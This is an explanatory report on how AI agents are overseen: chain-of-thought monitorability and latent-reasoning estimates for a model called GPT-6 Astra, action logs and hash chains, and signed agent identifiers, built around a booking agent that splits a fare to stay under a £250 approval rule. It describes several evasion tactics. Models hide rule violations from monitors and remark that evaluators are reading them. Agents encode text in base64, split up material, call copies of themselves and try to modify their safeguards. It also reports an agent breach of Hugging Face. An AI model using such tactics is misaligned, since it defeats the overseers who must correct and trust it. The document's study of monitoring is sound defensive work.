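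A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Some of the gain was a real improvement, since Astra's final answers more often acknowledged a hint that had influenced them. But some of it came from a test in which both models broke a rule and Astra was worse at hiding it. OpenAI notes that Astra had no less intention to hide the violation, so a higher score on this measure doesn't necessarily mean the model is more open.

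### Solving problems without writing anything

The other main measurement is how hard a problem the model can still solve without a reasoning trace. Researchers express the result as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. AISI's first estimate for Astra, in September, was 30 minutes on mathematics. *Astra is hard to monitor* repeats two warnings that came with the estimate: AISI had little time for testing, and Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

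*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an independent figure from a wider range of tasks. OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, so the researchers told the model to answer immediately and checked that it had used no reasoning tokens. They tested it on 37 sets of problems, including mathematics, programming, puzzles and strategy, and based their main estimate on the 31 sets with short answers.

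They assumed that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵃ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and a controls how quickly the chance of success falls. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

Astra scored at least 98% on ten sets of problems, and the tests included too few long problems to show where it would start to fail. The first calculation gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the margin of error was so wide that the figure meant little. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of problems, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

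A reader's objection to the imaginary problems has some force, because the estimate depends heavily on them. When the researchers varied the number and length of the imaginary sets, their central estimates ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, though even the lowest is well above 3 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same project had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra almost certainly passed 7 minutes in 2026 and may have passed 30.

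A horizon of 19 minutes means that Astra, working in its activations, succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human 19 minutes. In the researchers' fit, a is about 0.55, so for a 1.5-minute task, (1.5/18.7)^0.55 is about 0.25 and the chance of success is 1/1.25, or 80%. If the parts of a covert plan were independent, a plan with five parts, each as hard as a 19-minute task, would succeed about once in 32 attempts. With five 1.5-minute parts, it would succeed about one time in three.

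Astra's gains over GPT-5.5 were also uneven. Accuracy rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics, but only from 25% to 31% on sudoku. Some of the largest gains came on tasks that require a chain of dependent steps, such as following a series of lookups, where accuracy rose from 63% to 100%. Extra depth would produce this pattern, but better training could too, so it doesn't confirm the report about looped layers.

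Even meaningless text can improve a model's performance. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The extra tokens let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't increase the number of steps it can do in sequence. A monitor reading these tokens would see only a list of numbers.

Readers of the estimate disagreed about what it meant for oversight. One argued that Astra might already be impossible to monitor in the ways that matter, since a person needs only a few minutes to think about escaping and look for harmless-seeming first steps, and an agent on a long task can do this repeatedly. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes was too short to plan anything ambitious or evade good monitors if the companies were competent, which this reader doubted. Both readers treated human minutes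 as a measure of planning, although many of the tests used puzzles or exam questions. Under either estimate, Astra could make a small decision like the one about Ruth's split fare without writing anything about the £250 rule.

### Why Astra writes less

In September, Korbak said that OpenAI attributed the loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture or direct optimization pressure on the trace. Pachocki explained that models had become smarter even without written reasoning, and better at manipulating the reasoning they did write. They also worked in more complex settings, where their reasoning mixed with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the trace unsupervised.

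*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater ability explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains all of it. It estimates that Astra's general ability should have given it a no-text horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, well below AISI's figure of 30 minutes. Other possible causes include looped layers, accidental grading of traces, and training documents that describe how AI companies read them. Greater ability, which is OpenAI's explanation, would be the most worrying cause if it were the only one, because a developer can remove a faulty grader or a loop but will not want to make its models less capable.

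OpenAI's lifecycle study, published in November, examined each stage of development for the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracked improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. This supports OpenAI's view that much of the change came with gains in general ability.

Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that the study linked the loss of transparency not only to ability but also to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power. OpenAI's September statement therefore looks too simple, though the finding doesn't show how much of Astra's decline came from its architecture.

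The study also found that later training could raise controllability. Korbak had already seen Astra's controllability rise during reinforcement learning, whereas a small open model's score fell more than tenfold in the March study. Developers therefore can't assume that more reinforcement learning will make traces hard to control and so keep them honest.

A higher score also does not always mean a model is better at avoiding detection. According to Инк, some models with more control over their traces were no more successful at evading monitors.

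### AISI's December results and other developers

AISI revisited its forecast on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a longer technical report. In the technical report, Taylor and colleagues found that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected in May.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model AISI had tested reached only about 6 minutes. The 40-minute estimate is higher than AISI's September figure and is at the top of the independent researchers' best-guess range. This agreement with the independent estimate is reassuring but limited, because AISI tested only mathematics and the independent estimate depends on imaginary problems.

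Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces. AISI tested this only by telling the models to do it, and gave no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use. In tests by OpenAI and AISI, newer models were generally better than older ones at evading monitors when told to, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as finding a further increase in this ability in some tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

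Some models wrote as if they expected to be observed. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Such remarks are useful to an auditor, who might otherwise assume that good behaviour in a test shows how the model behaves elsewhere. They also make the rest of the trace harder to trust, because the model may have written it for the evaluators.

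Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, 凤凰网 reports. Anthropic said in July that Claude had important internal mechanisms that did not appear in its written reasoning, and that it was developing ways to observe them, according to Xataka's *Lo más inquietante de GPT-6 Astra y Claude Fable 5.1*.

Newer Claude models have not always had more control over their reasoning traces. The scores discussed in *Astra is hard to monitor* show that Anthropic's large Mythos models usually had more control than its Opus models, but with the standard prompt, Mythos Preview had more control than the later Mythos 5.1. Comparing companies is harder because AISI's September chart of what models could do without a trace included neither Claude nor Gemini, and each developer's statement about its own model relies on that developer's tests.

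### Evidence against the most pessimistic reading

A model that writes less may also misbehave less. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on its staff's use of Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, and it was better at respecting security restrictions and staying within its authority.

The number of flags depends on both conduct and detection, however:

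flags = cases of misbehaviour × share that the monitor catches

Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80 cases. If Astra also misbehaves 100 times but the monitor catches only 40, it raises half as many flags even though Astra behaved no better. The real distortion is probably much smaller, because OpenAI's monitors read actions as well as traces, but the monitorability results make some distortion hard to rule out. OpenAI revised the system card six days after release to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

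OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside ordinary, unrelated text. When a task required Astra to reason in writing, a monitor could find that reasoning. This limits the risk mainly to tasks that Astra can do with little or no written reasoning, though the range of such tasks grows as models get better at working without text.

*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model can benefit from its trace without using a secret code and still leave its purpose out. Someone plotting a revolution could use a notebook for train times and prices without mentioning the revolution, even if the police were reading it. This is consistent with the finding by Bürger and colleagues that monitors can miss what influenced an answer even when the model needed its trace to reach it. A secret code would be worse, because the model could then conceal its working as well as its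 purpose.

Monitoring still works better on longer traces. AISI found that models had trouble keeping specified content out of traces of tens of thousands of words, and most of Astra's disadvantage on OpenAI's suite shrank when it wrote more. Long, difficult tasks may therefore remain the easiest to oversee through the trace. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour requires long reasoning or is hard to hide, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

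Some monitoring might still be possible even when a model's reasoning is fully latent. Ferreira and colleagues gave small models questions along with a user's suggested answer, then tested whether monitors could tell when the suggestion had changed the result. Success depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written or latent. A written trace helped on maths problems because the working often didn't lead to the answer the model gave. It helped less on general questions, where many arguments can support the same answer.

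The models had only about a billion weights, and the researchers had trained them to rely on suggestions, so the results may not carry over to a frontier agent. The most consistent monitor also relied on the models' activations, which a developer can read but an airline, a regulator or Ruth's employer normally can't. If an agent's chain of thought were latent, these outsiders would have only its answer and any record it left of its actions.

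## What action logs can prove and what they miss

An agent that writes nothing about its reasoning still has to call tools, and the harness that runs the model can record every call in an action log. Chan and colleagues use the broader term "activity log" for records of an agent's inputs and outputs, which can include its reasoning and updates to the model's weights. An action log covers only the tool calls, so it keeps what the agent did separate from what the agent wrote about it.

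The log of Ruth's booking had only four columns. A fuller entry for the suitcase payment might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:04:05 | Put events in order |
| Agent instance | Booking agent, run 7714 | Separate this run from other customers' runs |
| Model version | The exact release | Test the same model again |
| Tool | Card payment | See what kind of action it was |
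| Arguments | Airline, £31, one suitcase | See what the agent asked for |
| Result | Confirmed, with receipt number | Match the entry to the airline's records |
| Credential used | Company card, no approval under £250 | See which permission made the payment possible |
| Instruction relied on | Ruth's message of 10:01:40 | Compare the request with the action |
| Parent task | Book the Lisbon flight | Connect the payment to the rest of the job |

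The harness can fill in most of these fields because it handles the request itself, but the instruction is harder to identify. The harness can record which messages were in the prompt, but not which of them led the model to act. If the entry relies on the model's own account, it has all the weaknesses of a reasoning trace. A safer method is to record everything in the prompt, including the web pages the agent had read. If the airline's page included an instruction for visiting software to buy luggage separately, that might explain the two payments better than the £250 rule does.

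### Sub-agents and parent links

The parent field matters most when an agent starts other agents to do parts of a job. Suppose the software company redesigns Ruth's booking agent to work this way. In the log below, the last column gives the request or entry that started each agent.

| Entry | Time | Agent | Action | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:05 | Planner | Start flight agent | Ruth's request |
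| 2 | 10:02:06 | Planner | Start hotel agent | Ruth's request |
| 3 | 10:03:30 | Flight agent | Pay airline £231 | Entry 1 |
| 4 | 10:03:41 | Flight agent | Start luggage agent | Entry 1 |
| 5 | 10:04:05 | Luggage agent | Pay airline £31 | Entry 4 |
| 6 | 10:06:52 | Hotel agent | Pay hotel £188 | Entry 2 |

Without the last column, an investigator would see only that three agents each made one payment below the limit. With it, the investigator can trace entry 5 back to entry 4 and then to entry 1, which also led to entry 3. The flight task therefore cost £231 + £31 = £262. If two hundred employees were booking trips that morning, the parent links would also show which luggage payment belonged to which flight.

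The same links help someone who wants to stop an agent, because stopping the planner might leave the other three running. But the harness can only record a parent link if it detects that a new agent has started. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent could call copies of itself through a model provider's interface, and that in 2024 nobody had a method for detecting when an agent had created another. The log might show such a call only as an ordinary web request. A user can also replace a finished agent with a new one that has the same goal and memory, and an investigator would then need to join the two logs.

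Parent links don't record influence between two agents when neither started the other, for example when they share a set of notes. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) assessed 22 tools for building and running agents and found none that fully covered behaviour arising from interactions between agents.

### What logging standards ask for

The fields in a real log depend largely on the software that writes it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names and formats for records of what software does. Its basic record, a span, covers one operation and can include a parent link to the operation that triggered it.

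OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for an AI agent's identifier and version, the model and the conversation. It has no field for the credential the agent used or for who authorised the action. Logs include the prompt's standing instructions and the message history, which can include tool results, only if developers opt in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the name of each tool called but makes the arguments opt-in as well. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, which is presumably why this content is opt-in.

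If the software company left these options off, the log of Ruth's trip would show three calls to a payment tool but no payees or amounts, so a reader couldn't tell that the agent had split a fare.

OpenTelemetry marks the conventions as still in development and has moved them to a new repository (*Moved*). Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, but OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing logging software not to switch versions by default. An investigator combining two companies' logs may therefore find the same fact under two field names.

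ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have drafted a more general standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the draft sets requirements and an information model for logging events in all kinds of AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the draft had reached the final-draft stage and a European companion standard was at the enquiry stage, with neither finished. The catalogue gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the ISO/IEC text. For now, OpenTelemetry's defaults probably have more effect on what investigators find.

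### Completeness

Even a log with all the right fields can be poor evidence. It may leave actions out, someone may have altered it, the agent may have helped write it, or it may reach an overseer too late. Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others.

A log is complete if every relevant action has an entry. Gaps often come from tools that nobody connected to the logging software. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add logging by hand for tool calls that automatic logging doesn't cover, so completeness depends partly on whether they remember to do it. An entry can also leave out detail. If an agent writes and runs a short program, the log may show one command even though the program sends five hundred web requests.

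Some gaps are deliberate. Chan and colleagues note that a log may record only actions above a chosen level of significance, to limit storage or protect privacy. A threshold of £50 would have kept Ruth's £231 payment but dropped the £31 one that reveals the split.

A log doesn't show when an entry is missing, so checking that it is complete means comparing it with another record. If Ruth's employer saw three payments on its card statement and only two in the log, it would know that something was missing. Other actions, such as reading a confidential file, are harder to check because they don't appear on a card statement.

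### Integrity and hash chains

A log has integrity if nobody has changed it since the harness wrote it. The usual technical protection is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short value of fixed length. Changing a single character produces a completely different value, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives the same one. Each log entry e(i) is stored with a value calculated from the entry itself and the value before it:

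h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

A toy function shows how this works. Start from 0, and for each payment multiply the previous value by 7, add the amount in pounds and keep the last three digits. Ruth's first payment, £231, gives 231. The next, £31, gives 231 × 7 + 31 = 1,648, which becomes 648. The £188 hotel payment gives 648 × 7 + 188 = 4,724, which becomes 724. Now suppose somebody changes the £231 in the log to £201.

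| Payment | Stored value | Value recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, £231 changed to £201 | 231 | 201 |
| Airline, £31 | 648 | 438 |
| Hotel, £188 | 724 | 254 |

The change breaks every value from that point on, so anyone who recalculates the chain will notice it. But a forger with control of the log could replace the stored values too, leaving 201, 438 and 254, which are perfectly consistent. Only someone who had kept a copy of the original final value, 724, could tell. (With the toy function, the forger could also change the hotel bill to £658 and get back to 724. Real hash functions make that infeasible.)

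An outside copy of the latest value is also the only protection against someone deleting entries from the end of the log. If the software company deletes the hotel payment, the remaining values, 231 and 648, still form a valid chain. The company could send the latest value to an auditor every hour, without sending the log itself. But Ruth's agent finished in under five minutes, so someone could still rewrite the log of the whole trip before the next value was due.

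An outside copy of the log can't reveal an action that was never logged. If the harness had missed the £31 payment, the next value in the chain after 231 would have been 231 × 7 + 188 = 1,805, whose last three digits are 805. The auditor's copy and the log would both contain 805, so the check would pass.

### Independence from the agent

A log is more convincing if the agent could not have written or altered it. The simplest way to ensure this is to have the harness write the log somewhere the agent doesn't have permission to access. This is difficult with coding agents, because their job is to change software and they may work close to the software that monitors them.

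*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) collects what AI developers had published about the controls on their internal agents. OpenAI acknowledged that its coding agents could inspect the documentation and code of their safeguards, or even try to modify them. Its monitor had flagged agents for disguising text in base64 encoding, splitting up material so that no single piece looked suspicious, and calling other copies of the same model. These tactics don't require altering the log, so a filter looking for a particular command can find nothing even when the entries are accurate.

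The company keeping the log may also have an interest in what it contains. If the airline sued over a fraud, the defendant would hold the fullest record. Chan and colleagues suggest that service providers could keep logs of their own. The deployer's log may better show how a service affects the agent's overall behaviour, while the provider's may reveal more about the impacts of the service itself. Matching logs from two companies with opposing interests are also better evidence than a single log, even one with an intact hash chain. The airline's server would have recorded two payments for one passenger 35 seconds apart, and neither the agent nor the software company could edit that record.

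### Delays in review

How soon anyone reads the log matters too. Carlucci and colleagues (June 2026) applied three safety analysis methods, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, to a generic AI developer whose staff write software with an agent. They based the example mainly on disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had reported that its monitor covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with a review about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people reviewed roughly thirty summaries a week.

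At 99.9% coverage, about 1,000 sessions in a million go unmonitored. That share is small, but it matters more if agents trying to avoid the monitor end up in it. The delay before review is probably the bigger problem. Both companies described reviewing sessions after they ended, and some sessions last for hours. If an agent does something harmful ten minutes into a six-hour session and the review comes half an hour after the end, the warning arrives six hours and 20 minutes after the action. OpenAI's later plan to check its agents at least every 30 minutes would shorten the delay considerably.

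An agent's code may already be in use by the time a warning arrives. A reviewer deciding whether to accept a change ought to have the monitor's risk score, the developer's endorsement, the company's rules, and the agent's code and explanation. But the score may come after the reviewer has accepted the change, and someone then has to decide how to respond. In one scenario that Carlucci and colleagues describe, the safety team correctly sees that it should stop an agent, but its approval procedure takes too long.

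Without the score, the reviewer relies more on the agent's own account. The explanation comes with the code, so the reviewer reads it before or alongside the code and tends to confirm the stated purpose instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues think this happens to careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. If Ruth's manager received the log with a note that the agent had added a suitcase at the airline's standard rate, the manager would probably check the rate.

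These weaknesses can grow without anyone making an obvious mistake. Staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and exceptions to permissions accumulate. The monitor stays tuned to the old model after a new one replaces it. Reviewers gradually come to judge the agent's later work against its own earlier code and tests.

The analysis shows how such failures could happen but not how often they do, because it relies on published descriptions of how the controls are supposed to work. It also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, and a scheming agent would make these failures worse.

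Another approach is to check an action before it happens. Apollo Research launched a tool called Watcher in February 2026 that does this for coding agents, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. A fast filter passes anything suspicious to a more specialised check, which can block the action or ask a person to confirm it. This deals with the delay but not with the difficulty of recognising a harmful action, since each of Ruth's payments looked harmless when the agent made it.

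### Whether a log can answer a legal question

A log could be complete, unaltered, independent and prompt, and still not show whether Ruth's agent had permission to pay. In July, Janssen (2026) proposed a test called evidentiary adequacy in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. Under this test, a record supports a legal finding only if some procedure can work out the true answer to the decisive yes-or-no question from the record alone, in every case the question covers. As with the indistinguishable states described earlier, no such procedure exists if two cases leave the same record but have different answers.

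Janssen argues that a record needs two things to pass. One is typing, which connects the recorded events to the category the rule uses. The other is the relation between events on which the answer depends, such as whether one event came from another or whether a permission was in force at the time.

In Ruth's case, the category is "purchase", because her employer requires approval for any purchase above £250. The table assumes that the employer counts a fare and its luggage charge as a single purchase.

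| What the record contains | Did the agent need approval? |
|---|---|
| Two payments, £231 and £31 | Unclear |
| The payments, plus a link showing that they belong to the same flight | Unclear, because linked payments might still count as separate purchases |
| The payments, labelled "fare" and "luggage" under the policy | Unclear, because the luggage might belong to another fare |
| The payments, the labels and the link | Yes, because the purchase cost £262 |

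Even the last record doesn't show whether a manager had given approval. For that, the log needs an entry for each approval that records who gave it, what it covered, and when it began and ended. A manager might have approved flights of up to £300 at 9:15 and withdrawn the approval at either 10:00 or 10:30. The original five-line log would be the same in both cases, but the payments at 10:03 and 10:04 would be authorised only if the approval had lasted until 10:30.

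The same test exposes other gaps. The log shows that 35 seconds passed between the two airline payments, but it doesn't show whether anyone with the power to stop the second one could have done so in that time. Janssen's main example involves two agents in one organisation. One is allowed to read confidential information about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. Both stay within their permissions, and the log records every action correctly. Whether the organisation broke the law depends on whether information from the first agent reached the second, which a list of permitted actions can't show.

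The argument may look circular because Janssen defines a bare log as one without the decisive information, then shows that such a log can't supply it. Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if companies' logs already contained the types and relations, but OpenTelemetry's lack of a field for authorisation suggests that many don't. Janssen plans an experiment that could settle how much this matters in practice. Expert panels would receive the same cases with a bare log, a log with links, or a log with links and legal types. Janssen has not reported any results.

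Passing the test is also only a minimum. Someone has to label the events, and a software company that labelled the suitcase as a separate purchase would produce a clear record with an answer that suits the company. The test also doesn't cover questions about patterns, such as whether a hiring agent is biased, because these depend on many decisions together.

### Logs compared with reasoning traces

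Some critics would rather rely on logs than on anything an AI model writes or judges. Inc. Russia reports that Simon Willison, a technology blogger who followed the agent incidents of 2026, prefers detailed network logs and traditional analysis tools to AI monitors because he worries that a malicious model may suspect another model is watching and try to fool the monitor. Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, thinks the problem is not fundamentally new and would control agents' access on the same principles as people's.

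The evidence on traces strongly supports this view. Training can teach an agent to stop mentioning a workaround, but if the agent still uses it, the payment appears in the log. A model that reasons entirely in its activations has to call the same tools as one that writes its reasoning down.

The main counterargument is that actions reveal intent late. The remark about keeping each payment under £250 could have appeared in the trace before the agent paid for anything. The log's only early sign was the ambiguous second search at 10:02:48, and the pattern didn't become clear until 10:04:05, when the airline already had the money. Zack Korman, whose company Embroidery makes monitoring systems, calls written reasoning the most reliable sign of trouble and compares it to malware that announces itself as malware.

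A 2026 case supports him on timing. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the public account summarised in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), monitors reading the agents' chains of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but nobody was running them. The comparison is incomplete without knowing how soon good network monitoring would have raised the alarm. Willison complains that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't monitor their networks carefully enough either.

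Overseers who rely on logs still need AI monitors. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the incident, said they could not have made sense of so much data without AI. A model reading a log might be harder to fool than one reading a persuasive explanation, but it could still miss a pattern spread over thousands of ordinary-looking entries.

A developer can keep both traces and logs, which is useful because traces are better for early warning, for as long as models keep writing them, and logs are better for establishing afterwards what happened. The airline has only its own server's log of Ruth's booking, and to ask for the agent's log it would first have to find out whose agent it was.

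## How agent identifiers link an action to a responsible party

Suppose the airline suspects fraud in Ruth's booking and wants to know whose agent made it. Its server log shows the network address behind each request, but that address may belong to a cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in much worse cases, such as a romance-scam agent that might talk to hundreds of victims. Each victim sees only an invented persona and has no direct way to connect the harm to the person running the agent.

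### What an identifier can name

Agent identifiers could fill this gap, but people use the term for labels on several different things.

| What the label names | In Ruth's booking | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact release of the language model | Could other agents have the same fault? |
| System | The booking agent, with its tools and standing instructions | Which product did this? |
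| Running instance | Run 7714 | Which log should an investigator ask for, and which agent should someone stop? |
| User | Ruth, or her employer | Who gave the instructions? |
| Deployer | The software company | Who holds the log and can shut the agent down? |

If the airline learned only which model the agent used, it could not tell this run from a vast number of others that used the same model. Ruth's name alone would let the airline ask her about the trip, but it would need her help to find the company with the log.

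*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the running instance, which is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction. Two instances of the same system can behave differently because their users may have given different instructions or an attacker may have hijacked one of them. The paper suggests a label with two parts, one for the system and one for the instance, so that a reader could look up either.

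An accurate agent identifier gives a regulator someone to question first, but it doesn't settle who is legally responsible. The EU's AI Act divides obligations among the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in what each of them knows.

### Disclosures, credentials and certificates

An identifier also differs from a disclosure, which tells people they are dealing with an AI but not which one. If Ruth's agent had phoned the airline and said it was an AI, the airline would still not have known whom to call back.

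A login credential, such as a password or an API key, gives access to an account. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that static API keys and bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, do not prove identity. Credentials also usually work for only one service, so the airline and the hotel could not use theirs to tell that they had dealt with the same agent.

A certificate is a claim about an agent's properties, such as which tools it can use or whether a person reviews its actions. The certificate's value depends on who issued it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TrustArc, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. The paper cites evidence that sites with TrustArc's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

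### Three proposals, 2024 to 2025

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI is the first-named author of three papers that developed the idea of agent identifiers.

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues treat an identifier as a label that the deployer attaches to some of an agent's outputs. Someone must decide which outputs carry the label, who can see it, and whether it names a particular agent or shows only that some agent was involved. A payment might need a label even if a web search does not. The label could link to an "agent card", which a regulator would consult after a complaint. The card could list the underlying system, the agent's goals and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. The paper does not give a procedure for withdrawing an identifier, though the deployer could shut down the agent and a website could refuse its requests.

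*IDs for AI Systems* discusses how the recipient of an identifier could trust it. An attacker might alter the identifier in transit, forge one in the deployer's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption protects against alteration, and a digital signature protects against forgery. Preventing misuse of a genuine identifier requires an additional technique that ties the identifier to a particular output.

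The same paper describes how identifiers could help with incident reports. In one scenario, an agent that recommends products malfunctions and floods several websites with requests. Each site could cancel the agent's access token, but the agent could still go to other sites. If every site saw the same identifier, the deployer would receive several complaints about one agent and could stop it everywhere. In another scenario, involving scam phone calls, police could already trace network addresses, so identifiers might only save time. Chan and colleagues also suggest linking identifiers to a database of past incidents. They want users to be able to tell when someone has compromised an identifier, but they don't design a way to revoke one.

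*Infrastructure for AI Agents* distinguishes an agent's identifier from the information it points to, which comes from identity binding and certification. "Identity binding" means checking the legal identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. Certification covers the agent's properties.

This separation means the link to a person doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name of Ruth's employer and release it only if the airline had a legal claim, much as an internet provider can identify a subscriber in a criminal investigation. The paper also explicitly includes revocation in certification, because a claim about an agent's behaviour may become outdated as the agent keeps running. Chan and colleagues don't specify when to revoke a certificate, and they treat incident reporting and the reversal of an agent's actions as separate systems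 that somebody has to build.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls infrastructure for identifying agents increasingly important, but describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature.

### A signed web request, step by step

The most concrete identifier for agents on the web is a signature on each request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the method in a draft for the IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. If the software company behind Ruth's booking agent adopted it, the process would go as follows:

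1. **Publishing a key.** The company creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes in a file at a fixed address on its own website. It doesn't have to register with a central authority or with the airline.
2. **Signing.** When the agent sends a request, the company's software uses the private key to calculate a signature over parts of it. These include the airline's web address, the address of the key file, and the times when the signature was created and expires.
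3. **Checking.** The airline fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and tests the signature.
4. **Finding the company.** The airline now has a web address that it can connect to the request. It contacts the company, which searches its own log and finds run 7714 and Ruth's instructions. A related draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a file in which the company could publish its identity, its purpose and the rate of requests to expect.
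5. **Withdrawing the key.** If someone steals the private key, the company removes the matching public key from its file and publishes a new one.

RSA, one common type of signature, works like this with very small numbers. The company publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. Its software reduces the signed parts of the request to a short number, say 4, with a hash function like the one in a hash chain. It then raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The airline raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the number it calculates from the request. If somebody had altered the request so that its number was 5, the two would not match. (Anyone can work out the secret 7 by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.)

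Withdrawing a key can be slow because websites store copies. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, a site may keep its copy for 24 hours. If the airline fetched the file at 9:59 and the company removed a stolen key from it at 10:00, the airline might accept the thief's signatures until 9:59 the next morning. The draft defines no revocation mechanism and gives the company no way to warn websites sooner.

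### What the airline still doesn't know

A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed certain parts of the request. That could be the company or someone who stole its key. The signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the purchase.

The signature may also cover less than the airline expects. A minimum signature covers the airline's web address but not the page or the contents of the request. Anyone who observed the request could reuse the signature for a different request to the airline until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. The signature covers the contents only if the company adds a hash of them, which is optional. Payment details would usually be in the contents, in which case a minimum signature could not prove that the agent had asked to pay £31.

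The manager's approval appears nowhere in this process. The software company could add a signed line stating that Ruth's manager had approved the trip, but the signature would prove only that the company's key had signed the statement, which the manager might never have seen.

Stolen or misused identifiers could also hurt innocent people. Chan and colleagues fear that investigators might trust identifiers too much and accuse users who lack the money or expertise to show that the system failed. They argue that investigators should probably not treat an identifier as conclusive or rely on it alone.

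### Adoption by late 2026

The standards are behind schedule. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* shows that the working group started in October 2025 and planned to submit its authentication method for approval by the end of April 2026. In September 2026, the method was still a working draft by Meunier and Major. Companies can sign requests before the standard is final, and OpenAI's cloud browser already does.

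The IETF group's charter covers agents that use websites on a person's behalf. It excludes the identity of that person, agents' dealings with one another, and services that software reaches through an API. If Ruth's agent bought the ticket through an airline's API instead of its website, the purchase would fall outside the group's work.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project to show how companies could identify their agents, limit their permissions and link their actions to people. The project would start with agents inside organisations and at first exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones that worry the airline. NIST was also still seeking answers to the questions that matter most here, which are how to revoke an agent's keys and how to tie its actions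 to a human's authorisation.

The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November, NCCoE was still inviting comments. The project's official page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, had a summary of the comments received but not yet the practical guide that the project is supposed to produce.

Agent protocols have borrowed most of their identity features from older software. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, relies mainly on OAuth, according to Booth and colleagues. OAuth lets an account holder give a program a limited access token without sharing a password. The token is a good way to control what an agent may do at one service, but, as Chan and colleagues point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, it can't link the agent's activity across services or link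 sub-agents to the agent that created them.

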